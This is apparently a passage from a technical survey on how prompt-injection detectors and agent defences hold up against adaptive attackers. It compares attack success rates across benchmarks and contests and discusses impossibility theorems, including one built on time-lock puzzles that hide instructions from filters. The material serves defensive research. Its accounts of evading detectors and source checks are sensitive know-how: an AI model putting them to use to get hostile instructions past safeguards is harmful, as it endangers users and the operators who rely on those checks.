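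Much of the recent progress comes from the models themselves. According to VentureBeat, in February 2026 an attacker with 200 attempts could breach Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded in one of 14 computer-use scenarios, whether or not the probes were on.

The Opus 5 card's section on prompt injection gives no false-positive rate for the probes, so operators can't calculate how many of their alarms are real. That rate matters more as models improve. Suppose 100 of a million tool outputs contain attacks, and 0.56% of those attacks would succeed against an unprotected model, the rate in the coding test. On average, fewer than one attack would succeed, and a probe with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms to prevent it. That is probably worthwhile if each alarm only adds a warning,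 but probably not if each one stops a task.

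## Attackers who design input against the detector

Researchers usually test a detector on a fixed set of attacks that were not written to evade it. Even recent benchmarks work this way. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the attacker draws texts from a fixed distribution, gets no feedback and never adapts to the detector. But an attacker targeting a particular email assistant can revise a message until it gets past the detector.

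### Fixed attacks and the best attack

Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 attacks in a test. An attacker who finds one of the five it misses can reuse that text every time, so the detection rate against this attacker is zero.

Let s(a) be the chance that an attack text a succeeds, F the collection used in the test, and A everything the attacker could write. If A includes F, then

max s(a) over A ≥ average s(a) over F.

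The attack success rate (ASR) on fixed attacks is therefore a lower limit on the ASR the best attacker could achieve, and the detection rate on fixed attacks is an upper limit on the detection rate against that attacker. Estimating how large these gaps are requires a search for better attacks, and the result depends on the searcher's knowledge, query access and budget.

### Knowledge, queries and budget

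Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of attacker access: the model's weights and internal activity, only its outputs with their probabilities, or only the final text. They assume a large computing budget at every level because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

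In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues try to model a realistic attacker. They assume the attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user asked for, and learns only how often an attack succeeded. For example, someone who plants a false payment instruction can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed.

LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack an email assistant, gave attackers partial knowledge of the system. The organisers explained each defence to the 839 participants and reported which stages each email had passed, but kept the assistant's system prompt and the exact name of its email tool secret (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025).

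AttriGuard's developers gave their simulated attacker the most information.

| Test | What the attacker knows | Feedback | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PIDS-Bench* | No details of the detector | None | Fixed texts |
| AutoDojo | The general types of defence in use | Number of successes | Six rounds per target |
| LLMail-Inject | How each defence works | Stages passed | No penalty for failed attempts |
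| AttriGuard | The defence, the agent and the user's task | The agent's outputs and the defence's decisions | 200 attempts per case |

These differences can change the result greatly. With Gemini-2.5 Flash as the agent, the AutoDojo attacker succeeded against the classifier PIGuard in 4.6% of AgentDojo cases. AttriGuard reports 52.5% for the same classifier, model and benchmark. The two papers used different samples of cases, and an AutoDojo text has to work for several users' requests at once, so the budget isn't the only cause of the gap. Still, an operator who read only the first figure would think PIGuard fairly robust.

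In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li isolated the effect of repeated attempts by changing only how long the attack could continue, while keeping the same 21 scenarios, attacking models and defending models. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% when counting only the attacker's first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds in which the attacker could react to earlier replies.

### Developers' tests of their own detectors

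He et al. ran one of the more demanding tests that a team has published of its own detector, AttriGuard, which re-runs the agent with weakened tool outputs and blocks tool calls that do not reappear. They adapted an automated attack search from Nasr et al. and applied it to 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases, with up to 200 attempts at each. They also tested the three other defences that had done best against fixed attacks with each model. One of these was Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

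| Defence | Gemini-2.5, fixed attacks | Gemini-2.5, adaptive | Llama-3.3, fixed attacks | Llama-3.3, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| PromptArmor | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| MELON | 0.0 | 82.0 | – | – |
| Meta SecAlign | – | – | 1.6 | 24.6 |
| AttriGuard | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

Three of the four defences tested on Gemini had the same perfect score against fixed attacks. Under adaptive attack, their attack success rates ranged from 6.6% to 82.0%, so an operator could not have used the fixed-attack results to choose among them.

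AttriGuard's 6.6% is four cases out of 61, consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 16% for this kind of search. PromptArmor's 29.5% is 18 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain AttriGuard's lead. When He and colleagues raised the limit on Gemini to 500 attempts per case, the ASR rose to 90.2% for MELON, 57.4% for PIGuard and 31.1% for PromptArmor, but stayed at 6.6% for AttriGuard.

For this test, He and colleagues used AttriGuard's strongest level of rewriting instead of the middle level they used for their main results, so the low adaptive ASR and the reported utility were measured at different settings.

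The search had access to a description of AttriGuard and information about which calls it had blocked, so this was a serious attempt to get past it. But He et al., who built AttriGuard, also chose the search method, the sample and the defences it was compared with. They write that AttriGuard isn't provably robust.

Some developers test their defences more narrowly. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages from documents, and tests it against an attacker who fully knows the algorithm and its settings. The attack succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one question-answering dataset and 23.2% on another. Both figures come from a single attack design, so they are weaker evidence about the defence than results from a search that can try hundreds of texts.

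### A contest with human attackers

LLMail-Inject tested detectors against human attackers instead of an automated search. The defences were TaskTracker, which reads the model's hidden states; Prompt Shield, Microsoft's text classifier; a language-model judge; and Spotlighting, which marks outside text. In some levels, an email had to get past all four. The organisers included TaskTracker developers and Microsoft staff.

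The table compares three measures from the first phase. The first is the share of recorded attacks caught afterwards, counting only emails that had triggered the email tool. The second is the share of teams that eventually succeeded at a task that required stealing a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third is the average number of attempts before a team's first success, across all tasks.

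| Defence | Recorded attacks caught | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |
| Combined | 99.7% | 16.6% | – |

(The first figure in the last row is for the three detectors, and the second also includes Spotlighting.)

The judge caught 99.4% of the recorded attack emails, but 31.8% of the teams that tried to beat it succeeded. Many of the recorded emails targeted other defences, and a team needed only one success. For an operator, 31.8% is the closer estimate of the chance that a motivated team will get past the judge.

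The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who needs 500 emails gives the operator many more chances to notice than one who needs 89. These averages are only a rough guide to the effort involved, since they exclude teams that never succeeded and the number of emails varies enormously between teams.

Getting past a detector also made attacks less effective. About 19% of the emails that the defences flagged triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. A detector can therefore reduce harm even when attackers evade it.

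The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase, and no email succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all of them were active. Because the organisers changed the classifier, the judge, the system prompt and several other parts at once, Abdelnabi and colleagues can't attribute the improvement to any one change. The attackers also improved. The newer version of the text classifier caught 67.8% of the recorded attacks from the first phase but only 48.7% of those from the second.

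### What independent attackers found

Independent researchers have usually reported worse results for a defence than its developers did. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with an ASR above 90%, although developers had originally reported rates near zero for the majority. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight indirect-injection defences it examined, with ASRs above 50%. Known-answer detection checks whether a model can still repeat a secret string. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* reports that the method's detection rate fell as low as 1.5% because it relies on the detection model obeying the injected text.

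A failed search for attacks shows only that one method didn't find a weakness within its budget. AttriGuard's result stayed the same after 500 attempts, which is evidence that more of the same search wouldn't help, but a different method could still succeed. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

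A search also covers only the goals the tester chose. He et al. took their goals from AgentDojo, where the attacker typically tries to make the agent do something extra. The false values in FactAuthBench often got past AttriGuard, although nobody had optimised them against it.

A defence may still be breakable even if its developers have tested it against adaptive attackers. Ma and colleagues note that in 2020, researchers studying image classifiers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run such tests.

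### Defences enforced outside the model

Some of the strongest results on fixed attacks come from software that checks tool calls outside the model. For example, CaMeL and FIDES attach source labels to data, and Progent limits which calls are permitted. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned that researchers had validated all these defences only on static benchmarks. Adaptive attackers had already broken text detectors that looked just as good on such benchmarks.

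The warning is slightly overstated, as the paper later acknowledges. Progent's developers had tested some adaptive attacks and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%, but nobody had run the same independent, adaptive test across the different systems.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent. On average, 25.8% of standard attacks succeeded without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. A hand-written attack aimed at Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% without a defence to about 26% with Progent.

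An attacker who knows about Progent could still use the standard attack, so the drop in ASR from 4.2% to 2.6% means that the new attack was weaker. Narisetty and colleagues raise this possibility and describe the result as one data point on a weak model with a single attack template.

AutoDojo has since provided broader evidence. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, its search raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. Against DataFilter, which removes injected passages from tool outputs, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Against DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan but also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, it rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues found that defences that track information flow resisted attacks best. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also lowered benign utility the most on four of the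 five models.

Good results for one version of such a defence may not carry over to another. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach and Progent to command-line agents and tested each on five models. In nine of the ten tests, the attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without a defence. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but an operator's simplified version of CaMeL may also lack the original's protection.

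### Which guarantees depend on wording

The best-known reason to expect more from these defences is that part of their decision doesn't depend on what the untrusted text says. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, prove this for their own system. Before the agent reads any outside text, ROPE uses the user's request to decide which sources may supply each sensitive argument. When the agent proposes a call, a program without a language model applies the rule

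allow value v if v appears whole in text from a permitted source.

The decision depends only on the value, the rule and the text from permitted sources. Rewriting a web page that isn't a permitted source changes none of these, so the decision about that value stays the same.

The proof assumes that the labels on sources are accurate. An email system that let attackers forge a sender's address would violate this assumption. The stronger guarantee that no value found only in attacker-written text can reach a protected argument also requires a complete list of dangerous arguments and protection for ROPE's trusted records.

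ROPE shares the limits of other source checks. Wording can still steer the agent towards the wrong value from a permitted source, and some arguments, such as the text of an email, stay unrestricted. A mistake in reading the user's request could also lead ROPE to permit the wrong source.

The following table separates the parts of these defences by whether new wording can change their decision.

| Part of the defence | Example | Can new wording change its decision? |
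|---|---|---|
| Fixed check on a value's source | ROPE, CaMeL, FIDES | No, if the labels and rules are correct |
| Model that updates permissions after reading tool results | Progent | Yes |
| Model that judges instructions or actions while the agent works | DRIFT | Yes |
| User who approves an action | CaMeL, for some tasks | Yes, if the text misleads the user |

The measured results mostly fit this division. On AgentDyn, with agents running Qwen3-235B, the AutoDojo search raised the ASR against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% but had almost no effect on ROPE, whose ASR on fixed attacks was at most 0.3%. The same lead researcher developed AutoDojo and ROPE, so a test by another team would be more convincing. A source-based design also doesn't guarantee a low ASR. PFI, which hides untrusted content from the agent's planner, is source-based, yet more than 10% of adaptive attacks succeeded against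 it on the same model.

### A theorem about fast filters

Some researchers have tried to prove what no detector can do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that read a prompt and decide whether to pass it to a language model. They show that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a way to produce adversarial prompts such that the prompts can make the model behave harmfully, but no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the harmless ones. In other words,

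P(filter flags an adversarial prompt) ≈ P(filter flags a harmless prompt).

A filter that flags 1% of the harmless prompts would catch only about 1% of the adversarial ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve. In the classic version, the solver has to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. The creator knows the prime factors of n and can take a shortcut. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 21, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. Someone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and calculate 2⁴ = 16 straight away. In real puzzles, n is so large that finding its factors isn't practical.

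In the proof, a puzzle of this kind hides the harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. Unlike the model, the filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

The model in the proof is built to recover and follow such hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived, but argue that flaws which once seemed artificial have led to real losses. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts on a blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million. This example is a fair reason to take strange weaknesses seriously, but it isn't evidence that ordinary language models have this one. The theorem also gives no error rate for specific systems, such as Prompt Guard 2 screening input to Gemini.

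It also doesn't rule out slower checks such as MELON and AttriGuard, which run the agent's own model again and so don't meet the condition that the filter be much faster than the model. But Ball and colleagues prove two further results for filters with much more time, under other cryptographic assumptions. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. Both require a model that cooperates with malicious users.

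The filters in these theorems also have no access to the model's weights or internal activity, so the results don't cover probes that read hidden states. Adaptive attackers may still be able to evade such probes.

Provenance rules avoid the problem in a different way. They check where a value came from instead of trying to recognise harmful text. A rule that takes the recipient only from the user's contacts works the same way whether or not the page conceals an instruction. Ball and colleagues also prove that some harmful outputs are impossible to recognise efficiently, even for a filter that runs longer than the model. But where a value came from is a much narrower question than whether an action will cause harm.

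### Other impossibility results

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and colleagues argued that deciding whether a model's output has a forbidden meaning is undecidable in general, so no program can answer correctly in every case. A filter that makes some errors can still be useful. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out, about its own similar result, that proving a filter makes infinitely many errors sets no minimum for its average error rate and doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed. For example, there are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up only 0.1% of the first million whole numbers.

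*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that a defence that rewrites prompts can't simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every result safe. Safe prompts can come closer and closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. A defence that leaves them all unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites must also leave the prompt on the boundary unchanged. The result doesn't apply to detectors that can reject a prompt outright, which include most of the text classifiers that operators use.

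*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes an argument that is more relevant to source checks. If a genuine request and a forged one look identical to the agent, and it cannot verify either, any fixed policy must treat them the same way. An agent that acts on 90% of these genuine requests will also act on 90% of the forged ones, and it can stop every forgery only by refusing every genuine request.

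The paper doesn't prove that such a pair always exists, because that depends on what the agent can verify. If the email system authenticates senders, a forged bank email may be distinguishable from a real one even if their text is identical. But if the attacker has broken into the real sender's account, authentication will give the same result for both.
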